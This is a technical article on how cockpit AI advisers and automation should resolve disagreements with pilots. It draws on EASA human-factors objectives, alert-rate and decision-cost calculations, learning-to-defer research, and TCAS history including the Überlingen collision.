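| Objective | What the system should be able to do | What a test could check | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-04 | Request a cross-check from the pilot when procedures require one | Whether a request appears for every such decision | How long the pilot has to answer |
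| HF-05 | Identify a suboptimal strategy in complex normal operations, argue for a better one, and act on a rejection | Whether a rejection changes what the system does | How to rank strategies; whether the system may repeat its proposal |
| HF-06 | Diagnose a problem in complex abnormal operations, give its cause, remedy and consequences, and act on the pilot's arguments | Diagnoses of faults that testers introduce | Performance on faults nobody foresaw |
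| HF-07 | Detect poor decisions under time pressure, alert the pilot and help | Detection and false-alert rates on agreed scenarios | What counts as poor; acceptable values for either rate |
| HF-08 | Propose alternatives and support its positions | Whether it offers an alternative with a reason | How good either must be |

HF-04 is the easiest to test as written, because engineers can list the decisions for which procedures require validation and check that the system requests it each time. EASA modelled HF-04 on the rule that a second person checks certain actions, which also keeps that person aware of what is happening.

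HF-05 needs a scale for comparing strategies. EASA mentions time, workload, distance flown and time at the preferred altitude, but doesn't say which should count for more. A route that saves six miles, for example, may add to the pilot's workload. The part about rejection is easier to test, but "act upon" could still mean abandoning the proposal, revising it or raising it again ten seconds later.

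For HF-06, testers can introduce a known fault, such as a blocked speed sensor, and see whether the system diagnoses it correctly. EASA's notes on compliance deal mainly with failures in the AI system or in the services it relies on. The system should establish whether it has stopped working, is producing inappropriate output or is receiving unreliable information, and the remedy may be to withdraw it from use. This diagnosis could end a factual disagreement by revealing that the system's data are bad. Tests of the requirement to act on the pilot's arguments should include false arguments, since a system that accepted every correction would be useless as a check on the pilot.

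HF-07 is the hardest to turn into a test. EASA suggests detecting time pressure from the phase of flight, the rate at which the pilot uses the controls, or stress in the voice. It also holds that a decision can be judged only by the information available to the person making it. By that standard, a captain who has not received a new report of standing water may be making a good decision to land, even though the landing would end badly. The system should pass on the report, but doing so would not count as detecting poor decision-making. A manufacturer would need experts to label scenarios by what the pilot knew, and then to set acceptable rates for missed and false alerts.

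It is unclear whether EASA will keep these objectives or their 2024 wording. The agency's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, are based on Issue 02, and the trade site Unmanned Airspace reports that NPA 2025-07 includes guidance on human factors. But neither EASA's consultation page for that proposal nor its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions HF-04 to HF-08. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the NPA closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

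### Why most alerts could be wrong

Even a detector that does well in tests can be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose 1 pilot decision in 1,000 is wrong, and a detector catches 95 percent of wrong decisions but also flags 1 percent of sound ones. In 100,000 decisions, it would catch 95 of the 100 wrong ones and flag 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, about 9 percent, would be correct.

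To make half the alerts correct without missing more errors, engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1 percent to about 0.095 percent. They could also confine alerts to high-risk phases. Suppose those phases contain 5,000 of the 100,000 decisions and 60 of the 100 errors.

| Where the detector is active | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
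|---|---|---|---|---|
| All phases | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| High-risk phases only | 57 | 43 | 49 | 54% |
| High-risk phases only, with 5% of sound decisions flagged | 57 | 43 | 247 | 19% |

Confining the alerts removes about 95 percent of the false ones, but the detector then misses 43 errors instead of 5. The last row covers the case where sound and unsound decisions look more alike during a busy approach than in cruise. If they do, a false-flag rate measured over whole flights might be too low for the phases that matter.

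Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alert. A detector that reassessed the landing every second would make 40 checks from 500 feet. If each check had an independent 1 percent chance of a false flag, a sound approach would have a 33 percent chance of triggering at least one. Consecutive checks use nearly the same data, so the true figure would probably be lower, but a developer should still report false alerts per approach as well as per check. Requiring a warning to persist for three seconds would remove some false alerts but use up three of the 40 seconds.

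A detector can be useful even if few of its alerts are correct. When 9 percent are correct, there are about 10.5 false alerts for each correct one, so the detector is still worthwhile if the benefit of catching an error exceeds the harm from 10.5 false alerts. This comparison assumes that each false alert does a fixed amount of harm, but false alerts may also make pilots less likely to heed the correct ones.

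All these figures depend on what counts as a wrong decision. If the standard is airline policy, nearly every crew that continues an unstable approach is wrong, and alerts during those approaches would usually be right. If the standard is whether the aircraft would leave the runway, errors are very rare and almost every alert would be false. A manufacturer could therefore report a high or a low false-alert rate for the same detector, so a regulator needs to know which standard the manufacturer used.

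### Explaining a disagreement in seconds

An alert alone gives the captain little basis for judging whether it is correct. Giving a reason helps if there is time. "Go around, fifteen knots fast, wet runway, may not stop" takes four seconds to say at about 150 words a minute. With three seconds for the warning to persist and five for the captain to decide, the sequence takes twelve seconds, during which the aircraft descends from 500 feet to about 350, or from 200 feet to about 50. Below some height, the system can usefully give only the instruction.

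EASA accepts this limit. In its guidance, it calls for shorter explanations under time pressure and says that pilots may gain nothing from a real-time explanation in a time-critical situation. The system can provide the explanation afterwards, and pilots can learn before the flight how it reaches its conclusions. EASA calls this prior knowledge "latent explainability". Designers may also fix the amount of detail in advance, let pilots choose it beforehand, or have it adapt to the situation within set limits.

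The most useful explanation depends on the kind of disagreement. If the dispute is about braking, the captain most needs the source and age of the runway report. If it is about a forecast, the captain most needs the expected speed at touchdown, to compare with the current trend. If the captain is hurrying because of a sick passenger, repeating the risk of an overrun adds little, since the captain may already accept that risk. Pizziol and colleagues suggest displaying the cause of an unexpected mode change, for example that the aircraft levelled off because its speed was excessive and the selected vertical speed was inconsistent. An autopilot with written logic can generate that message from the events that triggered the change.

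A learned model has no such chain of rules to report. Software can produce a plausible reason after the fact, but that reason may not be what drove the output. EASA asks developers to ensure that explanations are valid. One check is to alter the factor the explanation cites. Suppose the system recommends a go-around and cites a wet runway. If it still recommends a go-around when testers change only the runway to dry, the explanation is at best incomplete. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, goes further. According to Halldale, it insists that the way AI systems generate outputs be open to scrutiny and rejects "black box" systems that nobody can understand or track.

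A confidence figure is easy to misread. If the detector above displayed "95 percent", meaning the share of errors it catches, the captain would probably take it as the chance that this alert is right, which is 9 percent. A better figure would combine the model's output with how often pilots are wrong in similar conditions, but even that would mean little outside the operational design domain. EASA therefore wants pilots to have procedures for warnings that the system has left its domain or that its confidence is low. A message such as "runway conditions outside tested range" may be more useful than a percentage, because it gives the captain a reason to discount the advice.

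To test this kind of assistance, Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) integrated a Stabilized Approach Digital Assistant into a research simulator at the Technical University of Munich and planned exercises with several airline pilots, using predefined measures of its effect on them. Such exercises can show whether a crew understands a message in time to use it, but they involve too few pilots to establish how often the assistant would be right about errors as rare as 1 in 1,000.

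## Deciding who should prevail

Suppose the captain at 500 feet has heard the advice to go around, understood the reason for it and still intends to land. More explanation will only use up time. Designers need a rule for which action the aircraft takes, and they have five main candidates.

### Five candidate rules

The simplest rule is that the pilot always prevails. This works well when the pilot knows about something the system cannot detect, such as a storm cell on the climb-out path, but badly when the pilot is mistaken, overloaded or unconscious. Letting pilots choose when to hand over a task doesn't fully solve the problem, because those who most need help may not ask for it. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a review of ways to shift tasks between people and machines, cites an experiment in which tired participants were less likely to switch on automation even when they were supposed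 to use it.

If the system always prevails, nobody can correct its mistakes. A faulty speed sensor could make it break off one landing after another while the aircraft ran low on fuel.

Another rule is to take the safer action, whoever proposes it. Some human crews already use a version of this. According to *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (Albright, 2019), a few airlines and most business aviation departments with highly experienced pilots let either pilot call for abandoning a take-off, and the crew must then stop. This makes decisions faster, but the captain may disagree with them. The rule also requires everyone to know which action is safer. Going around is usually safer than landing, but not with a fire on board. False alarms also add up. If the pilot and the system would each call for an unnecessary go-around on 1 percent of sound approaches, independently of each other, nearly 2 percent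 of sound approaches would end in one.

Authority can also depend on how much time is left to act. The pilot has it while there is time to think, and the system takes it when only a machine can react quickly enough. This fails if the pilot and the system estimate the time left differently, or if the pilot doesn't notice that the system has taken over.

Finally, the pilot and the system can negotiate, with a default action if they don't agree by a deadline. An exchange that takes twelve seconds from warning to decision could happen at most three times in the 40 seconds between 500 feet and touchdown. The default also favors whichever party prefers it, since that party can get it by refusing to agree. Having no default is worse, as at Nagoya in 1994, when a pilot pushed the nose down to land while the autopilot trimmed it up to go around, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

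### Who is likelier to be right

A pilot who is nearly always right may still be wrong in most disagreements. Suppose there are only two options, landing and going around, and exactly one is right. The pilot chooses correctly with probability *h* and the system with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. If both are right or both are wrong, they choose the same action. They disagree only when the pilot alone is right, which has probability *h*(1 − *m*), or when the system alone is right, which has probability *m*(1 − *h*). Therefore

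P(pilot right | disagreement) = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*)].

Suppose the pilot is right in 95 percent of decisions (*h* = 0.95) and the system in 99 percent (*m* = 0.99). In 10,000 decisions, the pilot alone is right in 95 and the system alone in 495, so the pilot is right in about 16 percent of the 590 disagreements. If *m* falls to 0.70 outside the system's operational design domain, the pilot alone is right in 2,850 decisions and the system alone in 350, so the pilot is right in about 89 percent of disagreements.

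If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, whichever of the pilot and the system is more accurate in the present conditions should prevail. But it may be unclear whether those conditions are inside the system's domain. Suppose that 5 percent of decisions fall outside it. Disagreements are more than five times as common there, so those decisions produce 22 percent of all disagreements. A disagreement is therefore a sign that the system may be outside its domain. Across all conditions, the pilot is right in 32 percent of disagreements, and the system remains the better choice until about 14 percent of decisions fall outside the domain.

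The pilot's and the AI's errors are unlikely to be independent. Both may rely on the same faulty airspeed sensor or the same outdated runway report, and a model trained on pilots' decisions may copy their mistakes. The table shows what happens if the less accurate of the two is also wrong in half the cases where the more accurate one is wrong.

| Conditions, per 10,000 decisions | Both wrong | Disagreements | Pilot right when they disagree |
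|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain, independent errors | 5 | 590 | 16% |
| Inside the domain, shared errors | 50 | 500 | 10% |
| Outside the domain, independent errors | 150 | 3,200 | 89% |
| Outside the domain, shared errors | 250 | 3,000 | 92% |

Shared errors strengthen the case for letting the more accurate party prevail. They remove equal numbers of the disagreements in which each party would have been right, so the less accurate party is right in a smaller share of those that remain. They also make agreement less reassuring. Inside the domain, the cases in which both are wrong rise from 5 to 50, and no arbitration rule can help with those because the parties don't disagree.

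### When one mistake costs more than the other

Running off a wet runway usually does far more harm than an unnecessary go-around. Let *L* be the cost of landing when the aircraft should have gone around, *G* the cost of going around when it should have landed, and *p* the probability that the pilot is right. By the same weighing of costs that set the threshold for an alert, a captain who wants to land should prevail only if

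*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

If *L* is 20 times *G*, the captain must be at least 95 percent likely to be right for the landing to continue. The aircraft should therefore go around even outside the system's domain, where the captain is right in 89 percent of disagreements. If the captain wants to go around and the system recommends landing, the threshold becomes *G* / (*L* + *G*), or about 5 percent. The captain should then prevail even inside the domain, with only a 16 percent chance of being right. The argument for letting the safer action prevail is that a mistaken go-around does less harm than a mistaken landing, so the aircraft should go around in both cases even though the party proposing it is probably wrong.

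The result is sensitive to the ratio of *L* to *G*. If *L* is only five times *G*, the threshold for landing falls to 83 percent and the captain outside the domain should land. Shared errors can also reverse the outcome when *L* and *G* are unequal. If the pilot shared nine in ten of the system's errors, a captain who wanted to go around inside the domain would be right in only 2.4 percent of disagreements, below the threshold of 5 percent.

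These calculations give each party a single accuracy, but pilots and systems can differ in the kind of mistake they make. A pilot may miss some dangerous approaches and make few unnecessary climbs, while a cautious system does the reverse. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, developed a criterion that separates the two. It compares the expected value of giving a failure-detection task to a person or to automation, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the costs and benefits of the outcomes, and the prior probability of a failure. If correct decisions cost nothing and *P* is the prior probability, then for either party

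expected cost = *P* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *P*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

In an invented example, the pilot misses 20 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 0.1 percent of normal cases. The system misses 1 percent of failures and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of normal cases. A false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 100. If a failure occurs in 1 case in 1,000, the expected harm per case is 0.021 for the pilot and 0.011 for the system, so the system should have the task. If a failure occurs in 1 case in 10,000, the figures are 0.003 and 0.010, so the pilot should have it. The preference switches at about 1 failure in 2,100 cases, even though neither party's accuracy has changed, because the system's false alarms carry more weight when failures are rarer.

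Expected-value analysis suits the choice of an allocation scheme, because the scheme assigns the whole task in advance. It is less suitable as the only basis for certification. A scheme with a low average loss can still carry a small chance of catastrophe that the regulator would not accept, and calculating the average requires someone to assign a value to lives lost in an overrun.

### The time condition

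The party that is right must also be able to act soon enough. An override helps only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm becomes unavoidable.

The time available varies greatly between cockpit emergencies. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, notes that an instruction from the collision-avoidance system arrives 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. A terrain warning arrives 20 to 30 seconds before a potential impact. In Pizziol and colleagues' simulator test, pilots took up to 37 seconds to react when the autopilot disconnected. All of them would at least have started to respond in time if they had 40 seconds, but with only 10 seconds the slower ones would not have reacted soon enough to use their authority.

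The condition also applies when the pilot overrides the system. If a system allows three seconds for a veto and the pilot needs five to understand what it is about to do, the pilot has no effective veto. But a longer veto period delays the system's action when the pilot is incapacitated and the aircraft needs an immediate response.

A fast system can wait longer than a pilot before it has to act. If a machine needs one second and a pilot needs eight, the machine can collect data for seven more seconds and give the pilot that time to solve the problem first. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft works this way. It warns the pilot to pull up and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond.

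Whether a system should act or only warn depends on how often the person responds. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) calculates the difference for cars. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer detects the danger, detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then responds. If these steps are independent and have probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.70, the warning works 66 percent of the time. Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to respond, so it works 94 percent of the time.

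Warnings and automatic emergency braking are equally likely to be triggered by mistake, but an unnecessary warning annoys the driver, whereas unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. Waiting for more data would reduce these mistakes, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. The delay is less harmful when the system brakes automatically.

Inagaki and Sheridan also distinguish "hard protection", which the driver cannot override, from "soft protection", which stiffens the steering wheel but yields to extra force. Soft protection leaves the driver with final authority but makes it harder to use by accident. In simulator experiments they describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but were less willing to accept a computer that blocked a lane change they wanted. The simulated computer never made a mistake, so drivers might accept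 a real one less readily.

### The rejected take-off

During take-off, this problem must be settled within a second or two. If an engine fails as the aircraft accelerates along the runway, the crew must either stop or take off on the remaining power. The choice depends on whether the aircraft has reached a speed called V1, which varies with its weight, the runway and other conditions. Code7700, a reference site for pilots, defines V1 as the maximum speed at which the pilot must take the first action to stop within the available distance. To stop in time, the pilot must therefore recognise the failure and react before V1. At 140 knots, the aircraft covers about 144 metres in two seconds.

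During take-off, the standard rule is to stop below V1 and continue once the aircraft has reached it. The safer action changes from stopping to continuing within a few seconds, so "the safer action prevails" has no fixed meaning. ICAO's *Takeoff Safety* analyses 97 rejected take-offs that ended in runway overruns and classes 82 percent as avoidable, including 52 percent that the crew could have avoided by continuing.

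Inagaki modelled the decision in order to find out who should make it. An alert indicates that an engine has failed, but it may be false. The pilot may misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, or hesitate because the evidence is unclear. The consequences of a wrong or late decision depend on the circumstances. The pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse it, decide, and begin to close the throttles.

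Inagaki compared the expected losses once the alert has sounded and concluded that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why the answer changes. Suppose 30 percent of alerts are false and the computer stops the aircraft at every alert below V1. In 10 percent of all alerts, the pilot hesitates for two seconds and then stops. Otherwise, the pilot recognises every false alert and continues. A prompt, necessary stop has a harm score of 0, and an unnecessary stop at low speed has a score of 1.

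| When the alert sounds | Cost of an unnecessary stop | Cost of a late stop | Expected cost if the pilot decides | Expected cost if the computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| At an intermediate speed | 2 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Just below V1 | 5 | 100 | 10 | 1.5 |

At low speed, a pilot can take two more seconds to reject a false alert and still have plenty of runway. Just below V1, a two-second delay takes the aircraft past the speed at which it can still stop on the runway. The pilot in the table is a better judge of engines than the computer in every row, but the computer should decide in the last row. The pilot would do better there only if they hesitated in fewer than 1.5 percent of alerts.

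Better displays could help pilots decide whether to continue or abort a takeoff. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, and the pilot has to work out which applies under pressure. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found experimentally that displaying "Go" or "Abort" worked better. But Inagaki reports that improving the display alone did not make decisions as accurate as moving authority between the pilot and the computer did.

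Two limitations weigh against turning this result directly into a design. Engine trouble prompted only 21 percent of the rejected take-offs in ICAO's 97 cases, so a computer that assessed only the engines would leave most of these decisions to the crew. Its authority would also depend on a correct V1. If the crew entered the wrong weight, the computer and the pilot would both use the same wrong speed, so the error would not cause them to disagree.

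The pilot's hesitation rate is also hard to measure. OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* cites an average of one rejected take-off in every 2,000, with 90 percent of them below 100 knots. That leaves about one in 20,000 take-offs rejected at higher speeds, or roughly one every 40 years for a short-haul pilot. Simulators can supply more cases, but pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

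Even the rule to continue after V1 has an exception. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, a crew that finds the aircraft cannot get airborne must stop, even though it will probably overrun the runway. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 whose first officer rejected the take-off after V1, believing the aircraft was unsafe to fly. The aircraft stopped 500 metres from the end of a 3,000-metre runway without injuries or damage. The Dutch Safety Board neither blamed nor endorsed the decision. A computer that always enforced the rule would have prevented that stop, and would also prevent one in which the aircraft really could not fly.

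### Learning to defer

Inagaki's model starts with probabilities that an analyst supplies. Machine-learning researchers have instead tried to train models to learn from data when to hand a decision to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) built on earlier work and gave this approach much of its current mathematical form. Its system combines a classifier that produces an answer with a rejector that determines whether to use that answer or defer to the human expert.

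If every error costs the same, the ideal rejector defers whenever the expert's probability of being right in this particular case is at least as high as that of the classifier's best answer. Neither probability is directly observable. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as an extra answer and train all the answers together. For the approach to the wet runway, the model would produce scores for landing, going around and deferring, and convert them into shares that add up to 1. The training loss for each past approach is

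−log(share of the correct action) − [1 if the human was right, otherwise 0] × log(share of "defer").

The first term rewards the model for favouring the correct action. The second rewards it for deferring, but only when the human was right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising this loss produces the ideal rejector. Suppose that in a given situation going around is right with probability 0.8, and pilots choose correctly with probability 0.9. Minimising the loss then gives shares of 42 percent for going around, 11 percent for landing and 47 percent for deferring, so the model defers to the pilot.

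Training the two parts together also lets the classifier specialise. If pilots handle gusty approaches well but misjudge wet runways, a model of limited capacity can concentrate on wet runways instead of being mediocre at both.

The method needs past cases that record the situation, the human's choice and the correct answer. Identifying the correct answer is a serious obstacle in aviation because it depends on the chosen standard, just as a detector's false-alert rate does. The standard used to label the cases would therefore decide the question of authority before training began. If pilots' decisions were judged by runway excursions, pilots would be right so often that the model would learn to defer to them almost always, but it would hardly ever defer if their decisions were judged by airline policy on unstable approaches.

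The method also assumes that the human is available, has time to answer and is as reliable in service as in the training data. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses the last assumption. It cites a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Its rejector takes into account time and whether the expert's recent answers were right. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also deals with experts who change.

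In image classification, the new rejector raised the combined accuracy of human and model from 90.4 to 93.7 percent for an annotator whose performance dropped sharply, and from 93.9 to 94.8 percent for another. It also improved results on chest X-rays and hate speech. However, the experts were mostly simulated, and for the X-rays Mou and colleagues exaggerated the decline to distinguish the methods. When they replayed real annotators' answers to the images, the gains were similar, though one was too small to confirm with the available data.

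Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 percentage points in the image task. A pilot's fatigue may follow no such pattern, and feedback in a cockpit is scarce, because a safe landing doesn't establish that landing was the right decision. Feedback on the expert's accuracy is also limited to the cases the system defers, so a system that stops deferring to a tired expert may never detect that the expert has recovered.

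A more basic limitation is that the rejector assigns the decision before the human has answered, which is more like a planned handover than a disagreement. In a disagreement, the captain has already chosen to land, and a standard rejector doesn't use that choice as evidence. Mou and colleagues also recommend that experts remain able to override the system. If the pilot may take back a decision assigned to the model, the two can disagree again, and the designer still needs a rule for settling it.

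### Whether confidence can settle the matter

A simpler rule might be to let the more confident party prevail, by comparing the system's reported probability of being right with the designer's estimate of the pilot's. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that this rule gives the ideal answer if both estimates are accurate and the models are flexible enough. With limited models it can fail, because a classifier trained without regard to the expert may use its capacity on cases that the expert already handles well.

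In a cockpit, the greater danger is that the confidence estimate will be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the system always reports 99 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time outside its domain. When it disagrees with the pilot there, putting 0.99 into the disagreement formula gives the pilot a 16 percent chance of being right, although the true figure is 89 percent. The estimate would therefore favour the system in conditions where the pilot most needs to prevail.

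A separate check on whether the system is inside its domain could help more than a finer confidence scale. Suppose again that 5 percent of decisions fall outside the domain, and that a run-time monitor flags 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. When the pilot and the system disagree, the pilot is right about 18 percent of the time without a flag and about 77 percent of the time with one. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the flag is enough to move authority from the system to the pilot. If landing wrongly is 20 times as bad as going around wrongly, the flag isn't enough to let the captain land, because the captain would have to be right 95 percent of the time.

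These figures assume that the monitor's mistakes are independent of the system's. A monitor trained on the same flights as the system may fail to recognise the same unfamiliar conditions, and without a flag, a wrong recommendation would look more trustworthy.

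## Systems in service that can contradict the pilot

Aircraft already carry systems that can contradict pilots, and some can override them. Nearly all are conventional automation. The exception is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system whose logic a computer derived by optimisation, but it is not a learned system either. These systems matter here because most have been in service for years, with a record that includes fatal accidents, whereas the rules for settling disagreements with learned systems have mostly been worked out in calculations and simulators.

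### How collision advisories work

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, obtains the distance and altitude of nearby aircraft by interrogating their transponders, the radio units that also answer ground radar. Every second, it recalculates the time until their closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory up to 48 seconds before that point so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory such as "climb, climb", and a display shows which vertical speeds are safe.

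Two aircraft that both climb may still collide, so their TCAS units must choose opposite directions. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, explains how they do so. Usually one unit detects the threat first. It selects the direction that best fits the geometry and sends the other aircraft a message ruling out that direction. The other unit then selects the opposite one. If both units select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its advisory.

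EUROCONTROL considers "coordination" a potentially misleading name for this, because the units only transmit their selections and do not negotiate. The method resolves a conflict between two machines within about a second. But TCAS works independently of air traffic control, so its calculations do not include what a controller has just told the crew.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling both, as well as a delayed airliner at a second workstation, while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had removed the visual conflict alert from his screen and cut the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried to call him, but could not get through. The official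 German account, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), gives this sequence:

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS issues a traffic advisory | TCAS issues a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 21:34:56 | The pilot starts down; TCAS issues "climb, climb" | TCAS issues "descend, descend"; the pilot starts down two seconds later |
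| 21:34:59 | A copilot points out the climb advisory; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues "increase climb"; the descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | All 71 people on the two aircraft die |

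The Tupolev's pilot hesitated. Six seconds after the climb advisory, he pulled back on the control column, which stopped the descent from steepening. Then the controller repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller also said the other aircraft was to the right, when it was approaching from the left.

Both TCAS units appear to have worked correctly, but the Tupolev crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. ICAO warned pilots in one document to avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but in another left them their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The crew had completed TCAS training, but not in a simulator, because their simulators lacked the equipment. According to the BFU, the crew also did not consider, in making their decision, that the other aircraft had very likely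 received the complementary advisory.

The captain had no clear rule for choosing between the controller and TCAS. The controller seemed to know the traffic, and the crew had already started to obey him. But he did not know about either advisory, because TCAS did not transmit them to the ground.

### Giving the advisory priority

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even against a controller's instruction. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a blog post about the accident, dates ICAO's change to November 2003. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had already nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. The crews avoided a collision with late, abrupt manoeuvres that injured 100 people.

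Pilots must now comply with an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Even then, they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once the crew reports the advisory, the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's flight path. Stall, wind-shear and terrain warnings take priority over the advisory, so the crew doesn't have to decide which to follow.

This rule makes sense even if TCAS is not a better judge than the pilot in general. An instruction to climb is safe partly because the other aircraft may have received an instruction to descend, and a pilot who improvises could fly into its path. A system that recommends a go-around has no counterpart in another aircraft, so TCAS is good evidence for requiring pilots to follow a coordinated manoeuvre but much weaker evidence for making them obey an adviser based on machine learning.

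Pilots must also comply with many advisories that look premature. In Europe, more than two-thirds of advisories come before the aircraft have lost the separation that controllers must maintain. Complying usually does little harm, as with an unnecessary go-around, although a large deviation can create a new conflict with a third aircraft.

Pilots haven't always followed the rule. An older advisory, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly. A EUROCONTROL study found 15 cases in French airspace during 2004 and 2005 in which pilots did the opposite. Designers replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", which states the required action.

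After the Überlingen collision, the TCAS software was changed to account for pilots who don't follow its advisories. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advisories, but not when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Eight similar cases occurred in European airspace in the next five years. The current version, 7.1, checks whether each aircraft is following its advisory. If one isn't, the system can reverse the complying aircraft's advisory if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. At Überlingen, that would have left a window of about 22 seconds. Whether a reversal would have prevented the collision would have depended on when the software detected the problem and how both crews responded.

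On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can now fly the same advisory. The pilot may leave it engaged and monitor the manoeuvre, or fly by hand. The autopilot is designed to perform the manoeuvre at least as well as a pilot. EUROCONTROL reports that about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft had this function enabled by September 2021.

### Advice computed by optimisation

Engineers wrote TCAS's alerting rules by hand. For ACAS X, which the FAA has funded since 2009, they instead specified a probabilistic model of how encounters develop and assigned penalties to unwanted outcomes, such as collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals. A computer then calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table.

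The method is called dynamic programming. It starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards. In its standard form, the expected cost of being in state *s*, meaning a particular combination of positions and speeds, is

*V*(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*s*′)].

Here *a* is the advice, which may be none, *c* is its immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that the encounter moves to state *s*′ next. The sum covers every possible next state. Because the computer has already calculated the costs of later states, it can compare acting now with waiting.

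Suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1. Advising now would leave a 0.1 percent chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 2. If the system waits five seconds, there is a 90 percent chance that the aircraft will be diverging and need no advisory. In the other 10 percent of cases, the system can still issue one, which leaves a 0.5 percent chance of collision and an expected penalty of 6. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.6, so the system should wait. But if the late advisory left a 3 percent chance of collision, the expected penalty for waiting would be 3.1 and the system should advise at once. These figures are invented, but they show how the timing of an alert can follow from the penalties without an engineer writing a rule for it.

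ACAS X's measurements in flight contain errors, so about once a second it estimates how likely each combination of positions and speeds is, and uses this distribution to find the best action in the table. An engineer can trace an alert back to the probabilities and costs, but there may be no written rule that explains it. Mistakes in the model or the costs would affect the advice even if the computer had solved the optimisation perfectly.

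The evidence for ACAS X comes mainly from simulated encounters. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made the standards for ACAS Xa, the version for large commercial aircraft, applicable in November 2022, and European Union (2025) rules permit it as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1. But when Europe approved it in March 2025, some components still needed regulatory approval, and it was unclear when equipped aircraft would begin flying in Europe. ACAS Xa therefore lacks TCAS's long service record, and researchers' neural-network versions of the ACAS X tables are even further from having one.

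### Limits on the pilot's commands

TCAS leaves the controls to the pilot unless the autopilot is flying the advisory, but flight envelope protection can stop a pilot's command from taking effect. The envelope is the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which the aircraft can fly safely. On fly-by-wire aircraft, computers check the pilot's command against the limits of this envelope before moving the control surfaces.

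In normal operation, Airbus flight computers enforce limits that the pilot cannot override. On an A320, for example, they stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps retracted, exceeding 2.5 g. They also limit the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, to prevent a stall. If the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back, the aircraft produces the most lift the limits allow.

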